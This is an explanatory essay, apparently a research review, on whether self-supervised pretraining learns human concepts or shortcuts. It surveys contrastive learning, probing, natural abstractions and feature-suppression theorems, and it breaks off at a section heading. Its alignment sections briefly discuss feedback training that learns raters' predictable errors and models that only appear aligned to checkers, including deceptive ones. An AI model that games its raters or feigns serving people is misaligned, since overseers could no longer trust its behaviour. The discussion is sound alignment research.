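# Does self-supervised pretraining encode human concepts or convenient shortcuts?

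## What self-supervised training is, and what counts as a concept or a shortcut

Self-supervised learning trains a neural network on targets made from the data itself, without labels supplied by people. A language model learns to predict the next word of a text. An image model learns to fill in the hidden parts of a photograph, or to match two crops of the same picture. Developers usually run this training first, on very large collections of text or images, and then adapt the network to particular jobs, which is why they call the first stage pretraining. The representation, which is the pattern of internal activity that the network produces for an input, carries over to the later jobs. Nobody specifies which properties of the data the representation should record. It may record the categories that people use, such as "cow" or "past tense", or whatever happens to make the training task easy.

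Photographs of cows are the standard example of the problem. Most show a cow in a green field, so a network that labels them correctly may have learned to recognize either cows or green fields, and testing it on similar photographs cannot show which. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, gave cow photographs to a commercial image-tagging service. It returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99 for cows on an alpine pasture, but for a cow at the seaside its top five labels included water, beach and seashore, and no animal. They also trained a classifier on pictures from wildlife cameras. It misclassified 19% of new images from the camera locations used in training and 41% of images from other locations in the same region.

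That classifier learned from human labels, and training on labels rewards any cue that separates the classes. Self-supervised training replaces the labels with another task. Whether this stops the model from relying on shortcuts like the green field, or only changes which cues help, depends first on what that task is.

### Four families of objective

The objective, or loss, is the quantity that training minimises. Most self-supervised methods use one of four kinds.

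Contrastive learning starts from augmentation, a random change to an input such as cropping or recolouring. Two augmented views of one image form a positive pair, and views of other images serve as negatives. Training pulls the representations of the pair together and pushes the negatives away. Van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, introduced the usual loss for this, InfoNCE. Their version had no temperature; the form now common, as *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) sets it out, does:

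$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{InfoNCE}} = -\,\mathbb{E}[\log p], \qquad p = \frac{e^{s(u,v_0)/\tau}}{e^{s(u,v_0)/\tau} + \sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{s(u,v_i)/\tau}}$$

Here $u$ is the representation of one view, $v_0$ that of its partner, $v_1$ to $v_K$ those of the negatives, and $s$ the cosine similarity between two representations. $p$ is the probability that the model assigns to the true partner among $K+1$ candidates. The temperature $\tau$ sets how strongly differences in similarity affect $p$. If a view has a similarity of 0.9 to its partner and 0.5 to a single negative, the partner gets a probability of about 60% at $\tau = 1$ and about 98% at $\tau = 0.1$. At a low temperature, an easy negative therefore adds almost nothing to the loss, and most of the training signal comes from negatives that closely resemble the partner.

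The formula has no term for objects, so a network can lower the loss by encoding any property that two views share and other images lack. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues describe an example in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020), which introduced SimCLR, a widely used contrastive method. Crops of one photograph tend to have similar colours, and colour histograms alone are enough to tell images apart, so they conjectured that networks trained only on crops were matching colours. To prevent this, they distorted the colours at random. When they raised the distortion from one eighth strength to full strength, the accuracy of a simple classifier trained to identify object categories from the representation rose from 59.6% to 63.2%. The same change slightly reduced the accuracy of a network trained on labels, from 77.0% to 75.7%. The choice of augmentations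 therefore brings human judgement into a method that uses no labels, in this case the judgement that colour should matter less than shape.

Joint-embedding methods match the representations of two views instead of rebuilding the input. Contrastive learning is one kind; others do without negatives. They have to avoid collapse, the trivial solution in which the network gives the same output for every image and so matches every pair perfectly. DINO, which Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021) presented in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, uses two copies of one network, a student and a teacher. The teacher receives a large crop $x$ and the student a different crop $x'$, often a small one. Each turns its crop into a probability distribution over a fixed number of slots that have no assigned meaning, and training adjusts the student to reproduce the teacher's distribution:

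$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DINO}} = -\sum_{k} P_{\text{teacher}}(x)^{(k)}\,\log P_{\text{student}}(x')^{(k)}$$

The teacher's weights are a slow moving average of the student's. Two adjustments to the teacher's output prevent collapse. Centring subtracts a running mean so that no single output dimension dominates, and sharpening applies a low temperature to keep the distribution from flattening out. Pairing small crops with large ones encourages the network to learn properties of the whole scene that can be inferred from part of it. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, 2025) describes a later member of the family that also trains without manual labels. Its features work for many visual tasks without further training of the network.

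Reconstruction methods train a network to rebuild the input or its hidden parts. In the masked autoencoder of He, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, the procedure cuts an image into patches and hides a random 75% of them. An encoder processes the visible patches, and a small decoder, which the developers discard after training, predicts the pixels of the hidden set $M$. The loss is the squared error on those patches:

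$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MAE}} = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i\in M}\lVert x_i-\hat{x}_i\rVert^2$$

The share of hidden patches is high because a network can fill a small gap by continuing the surrounding lines and textures, with little grasp of objects or scenes. Even so, the loss still measures pixel error. Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction*, point out that penalising errors in reconstructing the input steers a model towards features that explain most of the input's variance, which are often not the ones most useful for telling objects apart.

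Next-token prediction is the objective behind GPT-style language models. A token is a word or a piece of one, and the loss adds up how improbable the model found each token, given those before it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} = -\sum_{t}\log p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

This training uses no augmentation, so the designer doesn't mark any property as irrelevant. Learning grammar and facts about the world lowers the loss, and so does learning spelling habits and the boilerplate of web pages. Kaiming He and colleagues observe that language is a human-made signal dense in meaning, whereas images are natural signals full of redundancy. Text already comes divided into human categories, so a language model that has human concepts may have copied them from its data rather than found them in the world.

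CLIP, an image model introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021), falls between these cases. It was trained on 400 million images with accompanying text, using an InfoNCE-type loss to match the images and texts in each batch. Radford and colleagues call this natural language supervision, and note that researchers have described similar methods as anything from unsupervised to supervised. No annotator sorted the images into classes, but people wrote the texts, and the developers gathered the pairs by searching for 500,000 queries built from words common in the English Wikipedia. CLIP is therefore only partly self-supervised. Where it groups images as people do, the captions may be part of the reason, so it provides weaker evidence than a model such as DINOv3 about what can be learned from images alone.

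### Features, human concepts and shortcuts

A feature is a property of the input that a representation may encode, such as colour, shape or grammatical tense. Interpretability researchers also use "feature" for units inside the network. A human concept is a category or property that people use to sort, describe and judge things.

Researchers were already using "shortcut" for cues of this kind; Chen and colleagues applied it to colour histograms. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gave the term a general definition and used it to cover failures that others had studied as dataset bias or the Clever Hans effect, among other names. The paper defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. A shortcut feature, then, helps with the training task but fails when conditions change, because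 it is only correlated with what people care about. The paper's toy example is a network that learns to tell stars from moons. During training, the stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. Three rules fit these pictures equally well: the object's shape, the number of white pixels (moons are smaller), and the object's location. Testing the network on more pictures of the same kind cannot show which rule it learned. When Geirhos and colleagues moved the objects, the network's performance fell to chance, so it had learned the location. They also describe a network that seemed to detect pneumonia on X-ray scans. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and combined this with how common pneumonia was there.

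A person has to decide which rule is the intended one; Geirhos and colleagues say it is "clearly in the eye of the beholder". Self-supervised training leaves even more to that person's judgement, because there are no labels to hint at the intention. Whether a representation relies on shortcuts therefore depends on what it is used for. Colour, for example, is a good way to tell which two crops come from the same image. It becomes a shortcut only when somebody wants to use the representation to recognise objects, and it would be the right feature for sorting ripe from unripe fruit.

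A feature's simplicity is separate from whether it is a human concept. A feature is simple when a network needs little computation to extract it from the input. This depends partly on the network's design. The star-and-moon network was fully connected; a convolutional network, which applies the same filters at every position, could not have used the location shortcut. Laboratory experiments have found that trained networks tend to favour simple features, which is known as simplicity bias. But simple features and human concepts overlap only in part. Colour is both simple and a human concept. The trace that a camera's compression leaves in the pixels is simple, but people don't use it to sort photographs. Fairness is a human concept that no short computation on pixels or words can extract. A learner with a strong simplicity bias could therefore learn both colour and the compression trace but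 not fairness.

A feature can be both a human concept and a shortcut. People recognise the concept "green field", for example, but a network that outputs "cow" whenever it detects one has attached that concept to the wrong word. We therefore need to find out both whether a pretrained model's features match human concepts and whether the features that drive its behaviour are the ones people intended.

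### Encoded, prominent and used

A network can "have" a concept in three senses. The corresponding feature may be encoded, so that an observer can read it out of the representation. It may be prominent, accounting for much of the variation between the representations of different inputs. Or the model may use it, so that changing the feature would change the model's behaviour. Most studies establish only one of these.

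The usual test for encoding is the linear probe, which Alain and Bengio introduced in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). The experimenter freezes the trained network, runs labelled examples through it, and records the representation $h$ of each. A simple classifier then learns to predict the label $z$ from $h$ alone:

$$\hat{z} = \arg\max_{c}\,(w_c^{\top} h + b_c)$$

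Only the weights $w_c$ and $b_c$ change during this step. If the probe predicts well on new examples, the feature is encoded in a form that a weighted sum can detect. The probe is linear because a more powerful classifier might learn to compute the feature itself. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews a control for this by Hewitt and Liang, who trained probes on random labels that could only be memorised. Linear probes mostly failed to memorise them, which is the desired result, while more complex probes often succeeded.

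A probe score means little without a baseline. Van den Oord and colleagues probed their speech model for 41 phones, the individual sounds of speech. A linear probe reached 64.6% accuracy, against 27.6% on an untrained network of the same design and 74.6% for a network trained entirely on the labels. Adding one hidden layer to the probe raised its accuracy to 72.5%, so some of the information was present but a linear classifier could not extract it. A low linear probe score can also understate how useful an encoder is as a starting point for recognition. When He and colleagues deepened their masked autoencoder's decoder from one block to eight, linear probing of the encoder rose from 65.5% to 73.5%. Fine-tuning, which trains the whole network further on labelled examples, gave nearly the same accuracy for both, 84.8% with one block and 84.9% with eight.

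High probe scores can mislead in the other direction, by suggesting that a model uses a property it merely encodes. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models on data containing a property that varied randomly with respect to the task. Probes still recovered the property well above chance, so the models had encoded something that could not have helped them. Belinkov concludes more generally that a probe finds a correlation between a representation and a property, which leaves open whether the model uses that property in its predictions. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), recalls that probing studies produced a rich catalogue of what network activations contain, but still advises care in drawing conclusions from the presence of information.

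Measuring a feature's prominence requires something other than a probe, since a probe can pick out a faint feature by giving it a large weight. A nearest-neighbour classifier cannot reweight features. It labels an image by a vote among the stored images with the closest representations, and large variations of any kind affect which images those are. Caron and colleagues report both measures for object categories on the same network design. MoCo v2, a contrastive method, scored 72.7% with a linear classifier and 64.4% with nearest neighbours, while DINO scored 77.0% and 74.5%. The gap between the two scores is only a rough gauge of prominence, but these results suggest that object category was readable in both networks and took up more of the representation in DINO's. A feature can also drop out of the representation because another one already satisfies the objective. *Intriguing Properties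 of Contrastive Losses* (Chen, Luo and Li, 2020) calls this feature suppression, and its first example is competition between colour distribution and object class.

To learn whether a model uses a feature, an experimenter has to change the feature and see how the model responds. In *Stranger Things*, Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026) did this by changing which objects appear together, a modern version of the cow problem. They generated photorealistic scenes that showed an object either alone or beside things that never appear with it in COCO, a standard collection of labelled photographs. People correctly named the object in 98.3% of the scenes where it was alone and 97.3% of the scenes with unusual pairings. The accuracy of a DINOv3 network fine-tuned on COCO fell from 98.0% to 67.0%.

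Pretraining may not explain all of that drop. When Gairola and colleagues pasted extra objects into the fine-tuning images, the same pretrained network recognised 96% of the objects with unusual companions, so much of the reliance on context came from the labelled photographs used in fine-tuning. Some of it may still come from pretraining. A linear probe on the frozen DINOv3, tested on real photographs, scored 71.8 when objects had typical companions and 63.2 when they had unusual ones (on a scale to 100 that combines precision and recall), and changing the training images had little effect on its performance. But the probe, too, was trained on COCO, so it is unclear how much of the reliance comes from each stage.

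These uncertainties matter for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, because of a claim that pretrained models converge on the abstractions people use, since prediction requires them. If so, alignment training would only have to point a model to a concept it already has, such as honesty. If the model has instead learned a correlate of honesty, such as a confident tone, training may reinforce that correlate, and the model may pass every test until conditions change. Theory addresses which features prediction should favour, and controlled experiments show which ones networks learn when the alternatives are known. Audits of released models, comparisons with people and between models, and tests on language models then show how far the claim holds for systems in use.

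## The theoretical case that prediction leads to human concepts

In *Alignment By Default* (2020), the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that prediction leads to human concepts under certain conditions. He first gives an example where it doesn't, a simulation that predicts everything a forest will do by tracking every molecule. The simulation contains the trees, but no variable stands for "tree", and picking the trees out from the molecules would take a lot of work. Since even perfect prediction is not enough to produce human concepts, Wentworth's argument depends on the predictor being too limited to track every molecule.

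### From trees to values

The argument has four premises:

1. A predictor with limited capacity needs summaries of what matters far away. Noise drowns out most details of an object before they can affect anything at a distance in a predictable way, so a system that cannot carry all the details does best to keep the few that still matter elsewhere.
2. "Tree" is such a summary. It leaves out the position of each cell and the pattern of the bark, and keeps what one tree reveals about other trees. Wentworth calls a summary of this kind a natural abstraction.
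3. Human values are probably available in the same way. "Human" is a natural abstraction too, and people have values roughly as trees have branching patterns, so a good summary of people should contain their values as one component.
4. A later training stage can score well by using the ready-made concept. If developers train the pretrained model further on feedback about what people want, reusing its concept of human values is an easy way to predict that feedback.

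The first two premises rest on the natural abstraction hypothesis, the general claim that many kinds of learner, including people and neural networks, will arrive at the same summaries of the world. (The Platonic Representation Hypothesis is the related claim that neural networks converge on similar representations.) As evidence, Wentworth points to networks of various designs in which a single neuron, or a single direction in the network's activity, responds to trees. He also argues that human values could be summarized neatly even if they are a jumble of evolutionary accidents, because trees are too and "tree" is still a useful concept.

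Wentworth estimated about a 70% chance that a broad class of predictive systems would end up with a simple embedding of human values, meaning that some simple feature of the network's activity corresponds to those values. If they did, he gave later training a 10 to 20% chance of producing an aligned system. He put the overall chance of getting an aligned system this way at about 10% in the short term, and perhaps half that in the long run, when the first aligned system would have to help align its successors.

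He later clarified what the 70% covered. By then he was at least 85% confident that the things people care about are natural abstractions, but less sure that values themselves are, mainly because they differ so much between cultures. This distinction weakens the third premise, despite the higher estimate. A network can have clear concepts of health, freedom and friendship without any variable for how people trade one off against another, and the fourth premise needs something like that variable.

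### The window

Feedback is only a proxy for what people want, because raters get tired, overlook errors and like confident answers. A network can therefore predict their ratings either from a concept of what people want or from a model of how raters behave, including their mistakes. The second method is more accurate whenever the mistakes follow a pattern. Wentworth hopes that the feedback is too noisy for training to select the second method, but good enough to single out human values from the other concepts in the network. He calls this range of feedback quality a window and grants that it may not exist.

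The window could be narrow, and collecting more feedback of the same quality can move training out of it. Suppose, for illustration, that ratings depart from what the raters want in 2% of cases, always in favour of an answer that sounds confident. In a hundred ratings, there would be about two such cases, which would look like random slips. In a hundred thousand, there would be about two thousand, enough for a network that has learned the raters' bias towards confident answers to predict ratings measurably better than one that relies on the concept of human values.

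In *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023), Wentworth kept his estimate of roughly 10%. He expected natural abstraction to basically work and the feedback stage to fail. He quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about advanced AI, who holds that raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". If so, a capable learner needs few examples to pick up those errors, and the window is small or absent. Developers might still find the window by trial and error, keeping the systems that seem to behave well. But this also favours systems that only look right to whoever is checking. The main failure Wentworth expected was this kind of deception, which need not be intentional.

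### Natural latents

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) replaces the loose phrase "a summary of what matters far away" with two conditions and proves what follows from them. The setup has two ideal reasoners, Alice and Bob, who observe the same two parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and make identical predictions about them. Their explanations may differ, because each has a model with its own hidden variable, or latent ($\Lambda_A$ for Alice and $\Lambda_B$ for Bob). Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, without knowing which latent he uses.

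The first condition, mediation, applies to both of them. A latent has to account for the whole connection between the two parts:

$$P(X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda)=P(X_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda)$$

Once the latent is known, in other words, neither part gives any further information about the other. The second condition, redundancy, applies only to Alice. Either part on its own must be enough to work out her latent:

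$$H(\Lambda_A\mid X_1)\le\varepsilon_{\text{red}},\qquad H(\Lambda_A\mid X_2)\le\varepsilon_{\text{red}}$$

Here $H$ is the uncertainty, in bits, that remains about the latent after seeing one part, and $\varepsilon_{\text{red}}$ is zero in the exact case. A latent that meets both conditions is a natural latent, such as the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. You can determine the temperature from any sizeable chunk of the gas, and once you know it, that chunk gives no further information about another chunk some distance away.

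If Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of Bob's, whatever mediating latent Bob has chosen. The proof of the exact case is short. Given Bob's latent, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent. Alice's latent can be computed from either of them, and the two results always agree. Two independent quantities that always agree cannot vary, so Bob's latent must already fix the answer. The result survives approximation:

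$$H(\Lambda_A\mid\Lambda_B)\le\varepsilon_{\text{med}}+2\,\varepsilon_{\text{red}}$$

where $\varepsilon_{\text{med}}$ measures how far Bob's latent falls short of full mediation.

The redundancy condition is necessary. Bob can use $X_1$ itself as his latent, since $X_1$ trivially mediates between itself and $X_2$, and he could also use $X_2$. Alice's latent can be a function of Bob's in both cases only if $X_1$ and $X_2$ each determine it, which is what redundancy requires.

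For example, suppose a coin of unknown bias is flipped 2,000 times, where $X_1$ is the first thousand flips and $X_2$ is the second. The bias, meaning the probability of heads, mediates exactly, because once you know it, knowing the first thousand flips doesn't help you predict the second. Redundancy holds approximately, because you can estimate the bias from the share of heads in either half. For a nearly fair coin, that estimate has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.5\times0.5/1000}\approx0.016$. If Bob has no notion of bias and only memorises the first thousand flips, Alice can still extract her concept from his memory by counting the heads.

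Wentworth and Lorell calculate the error for a cruder summary, which is whether heads or tails had the majority in the first half. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, someone who sees only the second half has an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority, nearly all of it from coins close to fair. The theorem then guarantees that the bias determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits.

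Whether a natural latent exists depends on the number of flips. *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, an informal companion essay, shows that three single flips of the same coin have none. One flip carries one bit, which is far too little to reveal the bias, and no other summary passes both tests.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem doesn't establish that human concepts are natural latents. The companion essay argues that "dog" is one. It takes as its parts two random collections of a thousand dogs each, because either gives a fair estimate of what dogs are like in general, while a single dog may have three legs. The essay also argues from language. There are $2^{2^{8{,}000{,}000}}$ ways to sort one-megabyte images into "dog" and "not dog", yet people usually grasp the word from one to five examples, so they must have done nearly all the sorting before they heard it. And because two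 speakers have seen different dogs and still understand each other, the concept must be recoverable from either one's experience, which is roughly the redundancy condition. This is decent evidence that people converge on the same concepts as each other. But people also share a kind of brain and a set of senses, so it is weaker evidence about other learners, and it doesn't address values specifically.

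Shortcuts can satisfy the redundancy condition too. Wentworth and Lorell illustrate redundancy with the colour of a bicycle, which can be recovered from any small patch of the picture. Chen and colleagues suspected that their contrastive networks used shared colour to match crops of the same photograph. By the theorem, every latent that fully explains the connection between two crops must contain anything that can be recovered from either crop alone, including the bicycle's colour or the trace of a camera's compression. The theory thus gives a reason to expect the shortcut alongside the concept, but it does not indicate which will be more prominent or which the model will use.

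Trained networks may not resemble Alice or Bob. The theorem requires identical predictions and latents that explain everything the two parts have in common. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that systems with limited bandwidth will tend to use natural latents, because a natural latent is the smallest summary that explains what the parts share, but they offer this as an intuition and do not prove it. In *The Plan 2025 Update* (2025), they call the question of how networks represent the structure of their environment "wide open". A commenter on that update argues that networks learn by small adjustments, each of which has to reduce the error a little, and that some problems offer no such steps. One example is telling whether an unknown subset of a string of bits contains an even or odd number of ones, where a partly correct guess at the subset gives predictions no better than chance. Training could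 likewise fail to find a concept that is the ideal summary for prediction, if only the complete concept improves the predictions.

The neurons that respond to trees show that networks can learn the concept, but this doesn't settle the matter either. The networks learned from photographs of things people chose to photograph, so the category may have come from the data, as it can with text.

A concept can be a function of a system's state and still be hard to find there. In an extreme case from cryptography, a one-way permutation scrambles messages so that no two give the same result. The scrambled version completely determines the original, yet no practical computation recovers it. Critics of the research programme raised this case in 2023. Wentworth agreed with them and said that the representation of abstractions had become his main line of work. According to the 2025 update, the theory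 still "says a lot less about how to represent it" than about which information a system must pass on. The molecule-by-molecule simulation of the forest satisfies the theorem, since its full state determines where the trees are. But Wentworth's fourth premise needs a concept that later training can find easily, which the theorem does not guarantee.

The critics' other main complaint was that which information counts as redundant depends on how one divides the world into parts. If two particles are always on the same side of some point, for example, the position of either one shows which side the other is on, so the side is redundant information. That redundancy can disappear when the pair is described by its midpoint and the distance between the particles. Wentworth replied that physics strongly favours dividing the world into separate regions of space and time, and that no creature's senses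 naturally mix distant regions. The critics doubted that this was enough, because physicists routinely use midpoints. The 2025 theorem assumes that Alice and Bob agree on a division. In contrastive learning, the designer chooses the division by choosing the augmentations. Colour is redundant between two plain crops of a photograph, but much less so once each crop has been randomly recoloured.

Two further criticisms largely succeeded. The first was that the early theorems described only what remains relevant at infinite distance, whereas most useful concepts matter at middling distances. The speed of a spinning gear, for example, matters across a room but is irrelevant in another galaxy. Wentworth conceded this, and the 2025 theorem, which tolerates error, partly fixes it. The second was that a hypothesis about the real world had led to worryingly few experiments. Wentworth replied that he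 had run small checks on networks that read handwritten digits, and that he cared more about finding the right concepts quickly than about producing defensible proofs. Few people are available to do more. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, part of an overview of AI safety research, estimates that one to ten full-time researchers work on the whole effort.

### Whether different learners need the same concepts

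*Abstractions are not Natural* disputes the core of the hypothesis, arguing that when two systems share concepts, it is almost entirely because the systems are alike. For example, a learner with a black-and-white camera will not form the concept "blue", and one with unlimited memory needs no summaries because it can list every case separately.

In the essay's best example, two programs with different goals play a game on a six-by-six grid of black and white pixels. Both can see the whole grid and flip any pixel, and both have to be short. The first scores points for black pixels in the top half and white ones in the bottom half, so it benefits from the concepts "top half" and "bottom half". The second scores points for white pixels around the rim and black ones in the central square, so those concepts don't help it. The essay says that if convergence requires similar senses, surroundings,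 constraints and goals, the hypothesis comes close to the trivial claim that identical systems form identical concepts.

Wentworth agreed in the comments that learners need to share an environment, but said they don't need similar goals or constraints. He said a lack of convergence among capable learners with different goals would prove him wrong. He argued that different senses only delay convergence. People can't see radio waves, for example, but they came to use the concept once they were capable enough. In his view, a weak or narrow system may use only some of the natural abstractions, but a highly capable one will use nearly all of them, because reasoning without them is either wrong or takes an enormous amount of computation. He also holds that the natural abstractions form a discrete set rather than a continuum, so even weak systems should use abstractions from that set.

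This reply makes the hypothesis testable, but its boldest prediction now applies to systems with very general abilities, and a network trained on one narrow objective may be closer to the programs in the pixel game. Another commenter put both programs on the same board. The first must now anticipate the second's moves, so it has a reason to learn "rim" and "central square". A language model is in a similar position, since it predicts text by people whose choice of words depends on human categories. This is a good reason to expect human concepts in language models, but a weaker one to expect them in a model trained on images alone.

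### Whether shared concepts would make alignment easier

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth guessed that his disagreement with Yudkowsky came down to the natural abstraction hypothesis, and gave Yudkowsky a 10 to 20% chance of being basically right to reject it. If the hypothesis is false, he wrote, people cannot reliably express any goal in terms that the AI uses, and nearly every technical approach to alignment fails.

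Yudkowsky replied that he would not be surprised to find a distinct concept of electrons inside an AI. He expects AI and human concepts to differ more when the concepts depend on the thinker's own workings. "Easy to understand" is one such concept, since it depends on who is trying to understand. He also includes human values and corrigibility, a system's willingness to let people correct it. Commenters on the 2025 update make the same point about love and humour. A commenter on Wentworth's 2024 post answers that anything that predicts people well has to predict behaviour that depends on their values, and will therefore represent those values fairly explicitly. This seems right, but it concerns only how a model represents people. An AI could use an accurate representation of what people want as easily to appear to serve them as to serve them, and the same commenter sees little reason to expect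 the AI's own goals to be related to that representation in a way people would like.

Yudkowsky's second objection is to the training methods. He doubts that current ones can reliably direct a system towards the intended goal, even if the network contains a simple counterpart of it. This objection does not depend on natural abstraction, and Wentworth agrees with it. Wentworth's own plan is to search the network's internal concepts for a suitable target, then write that target into the part of the system that does the planning. To do that, researchers would need to know how networks represent their concepts, which the theory does not yet cover.

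## What each training objective rewards, in mathematics

Wentworth and Lorell's theorem is about ideal predictors. A trained network only has to lower one particular loss, and its representation may omit any feature that doesn't affect that loss. How much it can omit depends on whether the network is trained to match views, rebuild pixels or predict words.

### Ties in contrastive learning

A contrastive encoder can ignore a feature completely and still reach the lowest possible loss, as Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, proved for a simplified model of images. In the model, each image has several features, such as colour and shape, that vary independently. Each feature is a point on a sphere, with every point equally likely. In the simplest case the sphere is a circle, and colour is a position on a colour wheel. The encoder's output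 is a point on a sphere of the same dimension, and no augmentation hides any feature. As the number of negatives grows without limit, the InfoNCE loss, less a constant, becomes

$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{2\tau}\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x)-f(x^+)\rVert^2+\mathbb{E}_{x^+}\log\mathbb{E}_{x^-}\,e^{f(x^+)^{\top}f(x^-)/\tau}$$

Here $f$ is the encoder, $x$ and $x^+$ are two views of one image, and $x^-$ is a view of a different image. The first term falls as the representations of $x$ and $x^+$ move closer together, and the second falls as the representations of different images spread out.

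An encoder could output only the position on the colour wheel. Two views of an image have the same colour, so the first term would be zero. The colours are evenly spread around the circle, so the outputs would be too, and by an earlier theorem of Wang and Isola no other arrangement makes the second term smaller. This encoder therefore reaches the minimum without any information about shape. An encoder that outputs only shape reaches the same minimum for the same reasons. Proposition 1 of the paper states that, for any feature, one optimal encoder distinguishes its values and another suppresses it, meaning that the encoder's outputs have the same distribution whatever the feature's value. A probe for shape on the colour encoder would therefore do no better than chance. Longer training cannot fix this, because the loss is already at its minimum.

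The tie depends on two assumptions. Colour must take many values, because if images came in only ten colours, the colour encoder would give a tenth of them the same output, and adding shape would lower the loss. The output must also have room for just one feature. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma et al., 2021) proves that, when the output is exactly the right size, a smooth encoder keeps everything the augmentations leave unchanged if it matches the views perfectly and spreads its outputs as evenly as possible. Suppression in Proposition 1 is therefore largely due to the output having too few dimensions, but developers don't know how many dimensions the features of real photographs need.

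If every negative has the same colour as the original image, colour no longer works as a shortcut, but Proposition 2 shows that every encoder that minimises the resulting loss also suppresses colour. The encoder can identify the true partner only by other features, such as shape. To reach the minimum, it has to spread the red images over the whole sphere by shape, and do the same with the blue ones. Red and blue images then cover the sphere in the same way, so the output carries no information about colour. When Robinson and colleagues made the negatives harder on synthetic images, the networks represented shape and texture better and colour worse. The proposition covers only the extreme case in which every comparison holds the feature fixed, so a mixture of easy and hard negatives may preserve some information about both colour and the other features.

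### Which of the tied solutions training finds

When several encoders minimise the loss, the training procedure determines which one is learned. Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, studied this for a linear network and a relative of InfoNCE that is easier to analyse. Each of their artificial images is a sum of a class feature (cat or dog), a subclass feature (fluffy or not), one irrelevant feature such as a grassy background, and noise. The images have far more dimensions than there are training examples, so the loss leaves many of the network's weights undetermined. Some of its minima keep the class feature. Xue and colleagues examined the minimum whose weights have the smallest sum of squares, which they treat as the simplest solution.

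That solution keeps the features with the most variance. Suppose the background has a variance of 0.9, fluffiness 0.8 and class 0.5, and the network has three outputs. The theorem adds a constant to this list, with a value of 1. The solution keeps the three largest entries, which are the constant, the background and fluffiness, so the class has no effect on the representation. With a fourth output, the representation would also include the class.

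Adding outputs to the network does not always help. The paper's second theorem assumes so many possible backgrounds that each training image has a different one. The augmentations slightly disturb the class feature but leave the background intact. The solution with the smallest weights then leaves out the class feature, no matter how many outputs the network has. An augmentation that disrupts the backgrounds would help.

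These theorems support only part of the usual account of simplicity bias. They treat a feature as "easy" if it varies enough between images to tell them apart well, which is different from taking little computation to extract. The theorems also concern the solution with the smallest weights, and Xue and colleagues only conjecture that gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure that trains networks, finds it. Their simulations are consistent with this, since the trained network lost the class feature once an irrelevant feature had more variance. But mathematicians still dispute whether gradient descent favours small weights or some other kind of simplicity in problems like this.

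### A preference for groups of equal size

Joint-embedding methods must prevent collapse, and they commonly do so with a term that spreads the representations out. Assran, Balestriero and colleagues (2022) found in *The Hidden Uniform Cluster Prior in Self-Supervised Learning* that such terms favour features that divide the data into groups of about equal size. They proved that several popular methods, including SimCLR under some extra assumptions, are variants of K-means, a standard algorithm that sorts points into groups around central points and works best when the groups are equally large.

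The effect is easy to see in Masked Siamese Networks, a method that assigns each image to one of several slots, much as DINO does. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MSN}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}H(p_n^+,p_n)-\lambda\,H(\bar p)$$

The first term measures how far the slot assignments of two views disagree. The second term uses the entropy $H(\bar p)$ of the average assignment $\bar p$ over a batch of $N$ images, which is highest when the images fill the slots evenly. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of this term. In a collection of leaf photographs, 10% of the leaves might be diseased, and each of two cameras might have taken half the pictures. With two slots, a network could sort the leaves by disease or by camera, and either way the two views of a photograph could agree perfectly. Sorting by camera gives the lower loss because an even split has an entropy of 1 bit, compared with 0.47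 bits for the 90/10 split by disease.

To test this on real networks, Assran and colleagues trained several methods on ImageNet, a large photograph collection with about a thousand classes of similar size. In one condition, each batch contained images from 960 classes; in the other, it contained images from only two, or eight for SimCLR. Every photograph had the same overall chance of appearing in both conditions. The narrow batches lowered ImageNet accuracy by 11.2 percentage points for SimCLR and 17.7 for Masked Siamese Networks, but only 0.1 for the masked autoencoder, which has no spreading term. Scores for judging distances in a scene changed by less than two points for all the methods tested, so the narrow batches mostly harmed what the networks learned about object categories. Robinson's second proposition suggests the same outcome, since a network cannot use class to tell apart images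 that share one.

Human categories are rarely equal in size. A few kinds of bird turn up in most people's photographs, and thousands of others hardly ever do. For a similarly imbalanced collection of plant and animal photographs, Assran and colleagues replaced the even target with the true species frequencies, which raised accuracy at naming species from 29.1% to 32.1%. Using a skewed target on ImageNet, where the classes are nearly equal in size, reduced accuracy on another set of everyday objects from 81.7% to 63.8%. To set the target well, a developer has to know roughly how common the intended concepts are before training starts.

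### Reconstruction and the size of a feature

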